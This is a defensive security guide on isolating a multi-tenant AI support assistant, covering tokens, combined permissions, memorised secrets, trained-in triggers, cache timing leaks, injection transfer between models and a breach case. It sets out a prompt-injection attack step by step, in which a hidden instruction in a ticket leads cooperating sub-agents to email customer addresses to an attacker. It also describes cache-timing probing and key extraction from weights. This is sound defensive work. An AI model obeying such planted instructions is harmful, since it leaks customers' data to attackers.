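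Attenuation doesn't stop the holder from leaking the token. If ticket 883 contains hidden instructions, the sub-agent might copy its macaroon into a message to an outsider, who could then read the ticket until 14:05. The runtime can prevent this by tying the macaroon to the sub-agent's certificate, or by holding the macaroon itself and adding it to the sub-agent's requests, as a broker does with keys. The sub-agent can still leak what it has read, and a leaked copy of the ticket stays readable after the macaroon expires.

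### Asking a central server for each token

The runtime could instead ask the company's authorization server for a new, narrower token for each sub-agent, using token exchange. The two approaches compare as follows:

| | Macaroon that the runtime narrows | New token from the authorization server |
|---|---|---|
| Offline use | The runtime can narrow it without contacting anyone | New sub-agents can't start work if the server is down |
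| Revocation | Refusing session 8812 cancels every token made from it | The server can stop issuing tokens, but existing ones may work until they expire |
| Audit | No central record exists of tokens that nobody has used | The server records every token it issues |
| Limits on combined access | The server can't see what the runtime has handed out | The server can check what other sub-agents already hold |

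Offline use matters most when there are many sub-agents. A coordinator that starts 20 of them with three tools each would have to request 60 tokens. With macaroons, the runtime could make all 60 itself from one macaroon per tool.

To make one sub-agent's macaroon revocable, the runtime has to add a unique label to it as a restriction, such as "sub-agent 4", and the ticket server has to keep a list of cancelled labels. Revocation isn't instant even with a central server. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a cancellation takes time to spread, that servers may keep copies of tokens, and that requests already under way will finish. A token that lasts five minutes may well expire before anyone decides to cancel it.

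The ticket server can log a macaroon's restrictions when a sub-agent uses it, so auditors can see which ticket the sub-agent read and when. The log won't include tokens that the runtime made but nobody used, which investigators might want to know about after a leak.

The support company already has an authorization server, and its tool servers accept that server's tokens, so issuing tokens centrally is probably simpler for it. Macaroons would make more sense for an assistant that starts dozens of sub-agents at once or works over an unreliable connection.

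### Permissions that are safe apart and harmful together

Suppose the shop's manager asks for a summary of the week's complaints and wants a copy sent to her bookkeeper. The coordinator starts two sub-agents, which run in parallel and share a file of notes. One can read tickets and customer records but can't send anything. The other can send new emails but can't read tickets or records. Each looks harmless, but an attacker can use them together:

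1. The attacker opens a ticket with hidden instructions. They tell the reader to include customers' addresses in its summary, and to add that the report should also go to an outside email address.
2. The reader follows the instructions and saves the summary in the notes.
3. The sender reads the notes and emails the report to the bookkeeper and the attacker.

Both sub-agents stayed within their permissions, so narrower tokens of the same kind would not have stopped the attack. Surapani and colleagues separate the question of who gave authority to whom from the question of where information came from and can go. Token restrictions deal with the first question, but the customers' addresses leaked through the shared file, which falls under the second. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined access among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

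*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a risk besides data theft, in which an agent can't access something itself but can approve another agent's access to it. At the shop, one sub-agent might be able to mark goods as returned and another to refund returned goods. Together they could refund a chair that the customer still has, which neither could do alone.

Parisel proposes a way to search for such combinations before deployment. The method draws a link between two agents if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. It keeps the link only if the agents' permissions are far enough apart to matter. To measure this, Parisel arranges the organisation's resources as a tree and calculates a distance:

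```
distance = 2^-(2D + 1) × sensitivity
```

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2. In the support company's tree, the company is at depth 0, its tenants at depth 1 and each tenant's tools at depth 2. Two tools at the furniture shop share the shop's branch, so D is 1 and the distance is between 1/8 and 1/4. Tools at two different shops share only the company, so D is 0 and the distance is between 1/2 and 1.

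A threshold of 0.3 would therefore usefully flag any link between agents at different shops. It would miss the link between the reader and the sender, because both work for the furniture shop. A threshold of 1/8 would catch that link, but it would also flag every other linked pair of agents that use different tools at the same shop. Parisel leaves the choice of threshold to each organisation. He presents the method as a formal model and reports no experiment on how many real problems it finds.

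Parkinson and colleagues take a different approach, in which the server that issues tokens remembers what a session has already had access to. It refuses to let one session combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out or change something outside. The record survives after a permission expires, because the model may still remember what it read. Sub-agents inherit the record, so the coordinator can't avoid the rule by giving each permission to a different one. As a session gets closer to the forbidden combination, the server also charges more for further access, against a budget that refills over time:

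```
multiplier = 1 / (1 - share of the combination already present)
```

Access costs 1.5 times the normal rate when one of the three elements is present and 3 times when two are, and the server always refuses the third. Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack on a coding agent, but have not yet tested it on a real one.

The support company can't apply that rule strictly, because nearly every conversation involves all three. The lamp refund required an email from a stranger, a customer's order and a reply. What it can do is limit two of the three elements:

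- A customer's session can read only that customer's orders, so a reply can't reveal anyone else's.
- The runtime fixes the recipient of every message. Replies go to the verified customer, and receipts go to the bookkeeper's address in the shop's settings.

The second limit would have stopped the theft of the addresses, because the sender could not have chosen the attacker's address. It would not stop the refund for a chair that the customer still has. To prevent that, the company could forbid any single session from both marking goods as returned and refunding them.

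Such a check can block legitimate tasks if it runs too early. Noyan tested rules that forbid pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. When applied after the classifier, the rules removed nothing further. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the risk points in three departments but blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which would not have used both permissions in a pair. This happened because the system removed one permission of each pair in advance, whether or not the task would use the other. Noyan therefore recommends blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission of a pair, though this version is untested.

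With sub-agents, the refund server would need a record of whether another sub-agent in the same session had marked the chair as returned. The authorization server can keep that record if every sub-agent must request a token from it before marking an item as returned or issuing a refund. If the runtime instead narrows macaroons offline, the tool servers have to share a record of what each session has done.

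## Allow for the weights that all channels share

The support company can give every tenant its own keys, tokens and broker, but all 50 tenants still use the same model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. This weakens the separation less than one might expect, because answering a message doesn't change the weights. When the lamp email arrives, the runtime sends the model that session's text, and the model computes a reply without storing any of the text in its weights for the next session. An attacker who tricks the model in the furniture shop's email session can misuse that session's context and credentials but gets nothing from tenant 23's web chat.

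Sharing weights causes problems if the company trains the model on tenants' data, if the model's server reuses computation between tenants, or if the company relies on one copy of the model to catch another's mistakes. The weights file also needs its own protection.

### Secrets that a model learns in training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's old support tickets. For each example, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that came next, whether that text is ordinary words or a key. One of the furniture shop's tickets still contains the customer-records key that an engineer pasted into it. If the company fine-tunes the model on its tickets, the model may learn to continue the words "records key" with that key. A customer of any tenant could then extract it through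 any channel, without access to the ticket.

A thief needs every character of a key. If a model writes a 32-character key one character at a time and gives each correct character a probability of 90%, it produces the whole key about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 99%, it produces the whole key about 72% of the time. Repetition in the training data raises these probabilities. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that duplicated samples greatly increased leakage from code models, and that smaller models leaked more of their fine-tuning data than larger ones.

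Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, tested a situation much like the support company's. They fine-tuned a model on customer-support data and passwords, then recovered 37 of the first 200 passwords. The passwords came from RockYou, a well-known leaked list, so the model may have been trained on some of them before the fine-tuning.

Models can memorise random keys too. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on code that contained 100 API keys from each of five services. Plain querying recovered an average of 28, 30 and 44 keys per service from the three models. It recovered 51 to 59 of the Google keys but 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys. Every training example contained a key, so a model trained on ordinary tickets would probably leak less.

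Zhao and colleagues also recovered keys from three deployed models, including OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They found all of these keys on public GitHub pages, and for ethical reasons they did not check whether any still worked.

Memorised personal data, such as a customer's home address, is a more lasting problem than a memorised key, which the issuer can revoke. The company also can't assume that an address is gone just because the model no longer reveals it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on people's names and email addresses, and then on unrelated text, after which direct questions recovered fewer addresses. Further fine-tuning, without any of the real addresses, raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had once seen the addresses, but didn't rise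 in a matching model that hadn't. The fine-tuning must therefore have made old training data easier to recover.

The effect was much weaker for random strings, so API keys may be at less risk. It was also much weaker after unlearning, which is training designed to remove particular facts. When Marinelli and Eckhoff edited the weights directly, they recovered none of the 37 passwords. But doing this would require the company to know which secrets the model had learned. If it can list them, it can more easily remove them from the tickets before training.

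### Passwords and triggers trained into the model

A company might also train a secret into its model on purpose. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to refuse all instructions unless the prompt contained the right password. The support company could try training its model to request refunds above £100 only after it reads a staff password.

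This would be a poor replacement for a credential:

| | Payment key | Password trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | The furniture shop's refunds | Every tenant and channel that uses the weights |
| How to cancel it | The payment service revokes it | The company retrains the model and replaces every copy |
| Expiry | The issuer can set a date | None |
| Log of use | The payment service records each request | No separate record, because the check happens inside the model |

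If the furniture shop's trainee learned the password in Slack, she could type it into tenant 23's web chat and it would work there too. The password would also end up in conversation histories and logs. And because the model learns the password only from examples, it might accept a similar password, or a persuasive message with no password at all.

Someone who tampers with the training data could plant a secret phrase of their own, usually called a trigger or backdoor. It would work everywhere the password does, and the company might not know it existed.

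The company should have the runtime check any password before the message reaches the model. The company can then replace the password without changing the weights. The refund server should enforce the £100 limit on every refund request, so that a trigger can't raise it.

### Separate adapters for each tenant

If the company wants to train on tenants' data, it can keep the results apart with adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In the common kind, LoRA, the training program learns two thin tables of numbers for each large table in the model, and the server adds their product to the large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, with thin tables 16 numbers wide, the sizes are:

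```
original table:  4,096 × 4,096      = 16,777,216 numbers
adapter:         2 × 4,096 × 16     =    131,072 numbers   (0.8%)
```

The company could therefore store 50 adapters in less than half the space of one more copy of the model. The runtime would load the furniture shop's adapter only for that shop's sessions. When the shop leaves, the company can delete that adapter, which is far easier than removing the shop's data from shared weights.

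*AdapterSwap* (2024) tested this kind of access control on a collection of web pages. The researchers trained adapters on different parts of the collection, and a search program picked the best one for each text from those the user was allowed to use. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Model | With access to the right adapter | Without access |
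|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The models predicted restricted text much worse without the right adapter, as they should. But this result measures how much the adapter helped, not whether an attacker could have extracted the text from it.

Problems start when one user needs several adapters, because merged adapters can interfere with one another. *PermDoRA* (2026) describes a system that can load a single adapter for a role or merge all those the role permits. *Locket* (2025) instead attaches one adapter for each feature that a client may not use, to make the model refuse requests for it. When the researchers merged several of these adapters, the refusals reinforced each other until the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". They fixed this by capping the merged adapter's strength in each layer at that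 of the strongest single adapter. The support company can avoid merging because each session belongs to one tenant.

*No More, No Less* (2026) proposes a permission-aware model that needs no separate adapters. One program reads the prompt and other information about the request, and a second chooses how much of the model's ability the request may use. A third enforces that limit by blocking some of the model's internal computations. The weights stay the same, so the operator can change the limit for each user and reverse it later. In customer support, an attacker may write the prompt, so the limit should depend on the tenant and channel the runtime has verified.

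Neither approach can replace the checks on tools, because both affect what the model knows or can do internally, while the refund server controls whether a refund is issued. An adapter also separates only the tenants, not the customers of each tenant. If the company trained the furniture shop's adapter on customers' emails, any customer of the shop could try to extract another's address from it. The company should use adapters for things like tone and return policies, and keep personal data in the records store, which can check every request.

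### How a shared cache can reveal a prompt

A model's server can also carry information between sessions, even though the weights don't. Before the model starts its reply, it processes the whole prompt by dividing the text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and computing two lists of numbers for each token. These lists are called keys and values, but they have nothing to do with credentials. The results for a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can save the results from the first and reuse them for the second. This saves money and makes the reply start sooner.

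The store of saved results is the KV cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how a server finds entries in it. The server divides the prompt into blocks and computes a hash for each, which includes the hash of the block before:

```
h(0) = H(first block)
h(1) = H(h(0), second block)
h(2) = H(h(1), third block)
```

The calculation uses only the text, so it gives the same result no matter who sent the prompt. One tenant's request can therefore match another's entries, and the response time can reveal the match.

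Suppose tenant 23 competes with the furniture shop and has what looks like an old copy of the shop's long instructions to the assistant. Its manager could find out whether the shop still uses them:

1. The furniture shop's sessions put its instructions into the cache.
2. Tenant 23's manager enters the copied text as her own instructions, starts a chat and times the reply.
3. She repeats this with random text of the same length.
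4. If replies to the copied text start clearly sooner, another tenant has probably used the same text recently.

*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) cites tests in which a cached prompt took 22% as long as an uncached one on one system and 9% on another. Over the internet, network delays and other users' traffic make this timing difference harder to detect.

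### Audits of commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial services for such leaks in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. The researchers compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts. They concluded that a service used a cache only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 million tests.

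Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one service. OpenAI did so on a service that converts text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within one customer organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its text-conversion service.

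The researchers could not reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token and one wrong guess spoils every later one. Each guess is also cached, so repeating the measurement may only detect the attacker's own earlier guess. An attacker can more easily confirm a long text he already has than discover what the lamp customer wrote. Prompts that follow a known template, with a few blanks for personal details, may be easier to attack.

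A later audit is more worrying for the support company. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. When he used separate accounts with each provider directly, he found no sharing between them. He then tried OpenRouter, a gateway that gives its customers access to many providers and by default uses its own credentials for all of them. The separation broke down:

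- Groq reported cached text in all the tests between different OpenRouter users.
- Replies from Fireworks started in 0.386 seconds on average for cached text, compared with 0.428 seconds for new text, a difference too consistent to be chance.
- OpenAI reported cached text in 4.8% of the tests.

When the OpenRouter users supplied their own provider credentials, Fahey no longer detected cache sharing between them. He tested one model per provider. The sharing had occurred because the providers separated caches by customer organisation and treated all of OpenRouter's users as one organisation.

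The support company's 50 tenants also look like one organisation to the provider, because the company uses one model API key for all of them. Creating 50 keys in the same provider account might not help, since Gu and colleagues found cache sharing between users of one organisation. The company needs a separate provider account for each tenant, or a provider that lets it divide the cache by tenant. Fahey warns that OpenAI's "prompt_cache_key" setting influences only which server handles a request, so two tenants with different values could still share a cache.

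If the company runs its own model server, it can add a secret value for each tenant to the first hash:

```
h(0) = H(tenant's cache secret, first block)
```

Every later hash depends on the first, so identical prompts from two tenants no longer match. The company can derive the secret from the tenant's key with the label "cache". It should also hide the count of cached tokens from tenants. The risk is greatest in web chat, where a reply may appear as the model writes it, and lower in email, where mail server delays hide most of the timing difference.

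### What separate caches cost

The cost depends on how long entries last. Suppose every tenant's prompts begin with the same general instructions and each tenant gets 200 messages a day, evenly spread. Suppose also that reading cached text costs 10% of the normal price, which is the discount Fahey reports for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The daily cost of processing those instructions, counted in full-price readings, would be:

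| Cache | If entries last a day | If entries last an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One for all tenants | 1,001 | 1,022 |
| One for each tenant | 1,045 | 2,080 |
| One for each customer, if each writes once | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Giving each tenant a separate cache adds only 4% to the cost if cache entries last a day, but doubles it if they last an hour, because the model has to process the instructions again every hour for each of the 50 caches. If each tenant's prompts begin with its own instructions, the tenants have no shared opening text to reuse, so separate caches add almost nothing to the cost.

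Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, because only that completely prevents users from learning about each other's prompts. They expect separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. That reasoning doesn't apply to a support assistant, where every customer's prompt begins with the shop's instructions.

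A faster solution is to share the instructions and isolate what customers write. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a similar system, SafeKV, which isolates only the entries it considers sensitive. According to figures cited in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, fully separate caches added about 50% to the time before the first token on one large model, while SafeKV added about 12%. SafeKV stopped more than 94% of attacks on average.

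*CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes another system that isolates only selected prompt beginnings. It isolates a beginning after a second user reuses it, so an attacker who is the first to try the right text may still detect it. The support company has an easier job than either system because its runtime builds every prompt, so the company knows where the shop's instructions end. On its own server, the company can allow sharing within each tenant up to that point and none after it.

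### An attack rehearsed in one channel

Even with separate caches, all channels share the model's weaknesses. An attacker can try hundreds of wordings in web chat, where replies arrive within seconds, and then email the best one to the furniture shop. If the company reviews each channel's logs separately, the email may look like a first attempt.

An attacker who sends 50 emails, each with a 2% chance of getting past the model, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through if the attempts are independent. They may not be independent when one model serves all the tenants. In the extreme case, a wording works on every tenant or on none, so a single untested wording has a 2% chance of working on all 50. An attacker who can rehearse can improve those odds by trying wordings until he finds one that works.

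Real injections fall between these extremes. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) tested attacks people had written for an email assistant, unchanged, on a coding agent with different instructions and tools. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-4o. The support company's channels are much more alike than those two systems, so attacks may carry over between its channels more often.

The largest set of results comes from a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They used one template to tell models that they were in a simulation with a control panel, and it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. But the most successful strategies differed among agents that used tools, agents that wrote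 code and agents that operated a computer. Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. The participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attacks, which real attackers usually can't.

Using a different model for each channel may help less than the company hopes. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) similarly found that injections that worked on GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. Attacks on weaker models transferred less well, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL in the competition worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may resist better, but an attack that beats the company's strongest model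 is likely to beat its weaker ones too.

Open weights, which anyone can download, let an attacker rehearse on his own computer. He can make unlimited attempts without leaving anything in the company's logs, and can use automated methods that need access to the weights. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), attacks developed this way on the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded 25–36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Offline rehearsal is therefore most dangerous if the company uses the same open model as the attacker, or a closely related one.

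The company should treat an injection that works in one channel as a threat to all of them. When staff find one in web chat, they should search the email and Slack logs for similar text and add any new check to every channel. Even if an attacker tests an injection in one channel before emailing it, each session's credentials still limit what the email can do.

### Why two copies are not two independent approvers

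The company might ask a second copy of the model to approve each refund, in the hope that an email that fools one copy won't fool the other. Suppose each copy is fooled with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors. The chance that an email fools both is:

```
P(both fooled) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)
```

The first term is the chance that both copies err if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra risk from shared errors. With p = 0.1, the total is 1% if r = 0 and 6.4% if r = 0.6. If r = 1, it is 10%, so the second copy doesn't reduce the risk. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or r for this assistant.

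Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes in other work:

- Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven open models to judge the same answers ten times. The correlation between one model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.
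- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. The average correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Between leading models and small open ones it was only 0.07.

If each reviewer were fooled 10% of the time and these correlations applied to refunds, a second reviewer would help this much:

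| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Both fooled |
|---|---|---|
| One model asked twice (Zhang and Martinez) | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.4% |
| Three leading models, average pair (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Nine models, average pair (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |

The last row is too optimistic. The small open models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would probably be fooled far more than 10% of the time. None of these tests involved prompt injection, either. An attacker who looks for wordings that fool both reviewers could make their errors more closely correlated than in an ordinary test.

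More reviewers add surprisingly little. The number of independent opinions that n correlated reviewers are worth is roughly:

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

At Kohli's average correlation, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In Zhang and Martinez's tests, ten answers from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found a strong correlation, 0.59, between different small models' errors in numerical estimates, so 30 answers were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

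Better models don't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Retraining the same model from a different random start doesn't produce an independent reviewer either. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36–0.39 between two versions that differed only in this way.

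A different model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But using the stronger of the outside models for both reviews did about as well, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models.

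*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looks for a way to choose models that fail separately. It uses a compression program to compare the writing of 38 models, because such a program can detect shared patterns even when the meaning differs. The pairs whose writing differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest, so the company could use such a test to narrow its choice of models but not to prove that two reviewers are independent.

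Tieman and Markou suggest comparing whole agents, including their instructions, memory and tools, not just their models. The company can therefore change what the second reviewer reads. If the reviewer receives only the order number, the amount and the warehouse's record of returned goods, hidden text in the customer's email can't reach it. The company hardly needs a model for this check, since a fixed rule in the refund server can compare the same facts and can't be manipulated by wording. For larger refunds, a member of staff should also look at the order and the warehouse record, because a summary written by the model could repeat the attacker's claims.

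### Protecting the file of weights

If the company uses a provider's model through an API, the provider has to protect the weights. If the company runs its own fine-tuned model on rented machines, it needs to stop anyone who can read a disk or a backup from copying the weights. A thief could search a copy for memorised secrets and rehearse attacks on it offline.

Encrypting the file is easy, but the machine needs the decryption key to run the model. The company can have its key service release that key only to a machine that has proved what hardware and software it is running. This is called remote attestation, and it resembles the check that a program must pass to get its workload identity:

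1. The company encrypts the weights with a random data key and gives that key to the key service.
2. The rented machine starts in a protected mode, in which its processor encrypts the memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. The processor records a hash of the software that started.
3. The key service sends the machine a random number.
4. The processor returns a report with this number, the hash and a new public key. It signs the report with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
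5. The key service checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key with the machine's public key and sends it.
7. The machine decrypts the data key and loads the weights into protected memory.

The random number prevents a thief from reusing an old report. If the model runs on a graphics processor, as large models usually do, that chip needs similar protection and its own report.

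The company can protect adapters in the same way, by encrypting the furniture shop's adapter under the shop's own key. Destroying that key when the shop leaves makes every stored copy of the adapter unreadable. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* argues that distributing extra weights securely becomes impractical as models and the number of access levels grow, but fifty small adapters on a few of the company's own machines should be manageable.

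None of this limits what the running model may do. The attestation report proves that the approved software started on genuine hardware, but a model that then reads an email with hidden instructions can still request a refund for a chair the customer has kept. Attestation also doesn't stop someone from extracting a memorised address by asking the model for it. If the company withdraws the decryption key, machines that have already loaded the weights will keep running until someone shuts them down.

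Encrypting the original weights of an open model achieves nothing because anyone can download them. The company should encrypt only what it has added, such as its adapters.

| Change | Separation that still works | Separation that fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning puts a secret into the weights | The issuer can revoke a key | Every tenant and channel can query the same memory | Remove secrets and personal data before training, and revoke any key that got in |
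| Training adds a password or trigger | The refund server's own limits | Any rule that only the model enforces | Check passwords in the runtime |
| Tenants share a cache | Separate credentials and contexts | One tenant may confirm another's prompt from response times | Separate caches by tenant, and don't share customers' text |
| All channels have the same weaknesses | Each session's credentials limit the damage | An attack rehearsed in one channel may work in the rest | Search every channel for an attack found in one |
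| A second copy of the model approves refunds | Fixed rules and staff who check the records | The two copies make many of the same mistakes | Give the approver verified facts instead of the customer's text |
| Someone copies the file of weights | Credentials, which the company keeps elsewhere | The thief can search the weights and rehearse offline | Release the decryption key only to verified hardware |

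## Test the separation, then rehearse revocation

A missing check usually causes no errors in ordinary use. If the refund server stopped checking the audience of its tokens, the customer with the broken lamp would still get her £40 and nobody at the company would notice. To find such faults, staff have to send requests that the system should refuse. They also have to practise cancelling credentials, because some will leak even if every test passes.

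### A test plan for the support assistant

The company needs three sets of forbidden requests, each paired with a permitted one:

| Forbidden request | Number | Permitted request that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Send each tool's token to the other three tool servers | 4 × 3 = 12 | Send the token to its own server |
| Sign a message with each channel's secret and submit it on the other two channels | 3 × 2 = 6 | Submit the message on its own channel |
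| Have each tenant's session ask for another tenant's order | 50 × 49 = 2,450 | Have the session ask for its own tenant's order |

The permitted requests are positive controls, like the successful GitHub call in the Corvic experiments. Only 57 are necessary (4 + 3 + 50), because each one is the control for many forbidden requests. The 50 order lookups also confirm that each order exists, since a "not found" reply could otherwise be mistaken for a refusal. If a permitted request fails, staff should fix the cause and repeat the tests that depend on it.

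The company can put a fake order in each tenant's records so that the tests never touch a real customer's data. The test program should send its requests directly to the servers. If the requests went through the model, it might not make a forbidden call, and the test would not reveal that a check was missing.

A server can also refuse a request for the wrong reason. The refund server might reject an ordinary ticket token because it lacks the refund scope, even if the server doesn't check the audience. For these 12 tests, each token should therefore have the scopes for all four tools but only one audience. Because such tokens would be dangerous if stolen, they should work only on the invented orders and expire when the test ends.

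The pattern of failures helps staff find the fault:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One server accepts all four tokens | The server doesn't check the audience |
| All four servers accept one token | The authorization server gave it too broad an audience |
| Web chat accepts a message signed with the email secret | Both channels have the same key, or the runtime tries every key until one fits |
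| One tenant can read the orders of the other 49 | Its sessions still use the old customer-records key |
| The other 49 tenants can read one tenant's orders | The records store has no owner listed for those orders |
| Two tenants can read each other's orders | They have the same identifier |

At five requests a second, the 2,450 tenant tests take just over eight minutes, so the company can run them every night. If the records server can't handle that many, staff can test a ring, in which tenant 1 asks for tenant 2's order, tenant 2 for tenant 3's, and so on back to tenant 1. These 50 requests catch any tenant that can read every other tenant's orders, or whose orders every other tenant can read. A random sample of 50 would miss such a fault 36% of the time. Neither the ring nor a random sample is good at finding a fault between just two tenants, so the company should still run the full set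 after any change to its authorization code.

The token and channel tests use one tenant's credentials. Repeating them for all 50 takes 900 requests, which is also easy to automate.

### The Composio breach

In May 2026 an attacker broke into Composio, which runs a broker like the support company's. In its bulletin, Composio (2026) gives the following path:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated, and got into an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report connector failures.
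2. Through the tool, the attacker gained access to the systems that repair connectors automatically.
3. The attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs tool calls.
4. This eventually let the attacker run any code in that sandbox.

The attacker also had some employees' Gmail tokens. Some of Composio's secondary systems let people log in through an emailed link, so the attacker used the mailboxes to enter them too. A calculation of the Gmail tokens' reach would have had to include those systems.

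The attacker obtained tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections, and between one and five connections to each of about two dozen other services. These made up about 0.3% of Composio's active connections, but one of the GitHub tokens gave access to Composio's own production code. The attacker probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 API keys that customers use to call Composio.

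The support company would miss a similar route if it tested only the four tools that serve customers. Adding one internal monitoring tool raises the number of token tests from 12 to 20. A tool that reports failures doesn't need credentials that can repair them.

Composio's response interrupted its customers' services. On 23 May it revoked the 5,241 cached keys and acknowledged that this might have caused downtime. It published an advisory on leaked API keys at 5 a.m. that day, and at 11 p.m. it began deleting every key created before the previous night. Customers who hadn't replaced their keys in those 18 hours lost service. Composio also restricted existing keys to network addresses each customer had recently used, so some valid keys stopped working for people on a VPN.

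Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that one customer turned off all its Composio connections on 23 May. Mintlify, another customer, disabled the affected features of its Slack agent and ended its integration with Composio. But Mintlify handled its own GitHub and GitLab connections, so Composio never held those tokens. This separation protected the type of connection the attacker took most often.

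### Why deleting a connection may leave its token valid

Deleting a connection in Composio doesn't necessarily cancel its token, because only the service that issued the token can do that. The customer or Composio has to ask the issuer to revoke the token, and in May they couldn't always do so in the same way:

| Credential | How to revoke it |
|---|---|
| OAuth token from a service that accepts revocation requests | Composio could send the request |
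| API key that a user had entered by hand | In most cases, only the user could revoke it, at the service |
| Google token for an app that a company's administrator had approved | The administrator had to remove the app in Google's admin console |

Composio revoked tokens at about 100 services and asked more than 50 providers to flag or cancel credentials that might have leaked. It said the connections it couldn't revoke made up less than 5% of the total.

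Google also refuses to revoke a token if someone has already deleted or disabled the OAuth client, which is the app's registration with Google, even though the token may still pass Google's checks. An administrator who deletes the registration first, thinking this is the safest step, can make the app's tokens harder to cancel. The support company should revoke all of an app's tokens before it deletes the registration.

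Clicking "disconnect" in Hyperagent removed the credential from Hyperagent but did not revoke it at the service. Hyperagent checked for itself that the OAuth tokens Composio had revoked no longer worked, and told users to replace their API keys.

Deleting a leaked key from published code doesn't cancel it either. A contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) left credentials in a public GitHub repository for almost six months, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). CISA had the repository taken down and revoked the contractor's access on the day it learned of the leak, according to ASIS International. Neither step disabled the exposed AWS keys, which Apostol reports worked for another 48 hours, in *CISA Contractor Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys in Public GitHub Repository, Report Says*.

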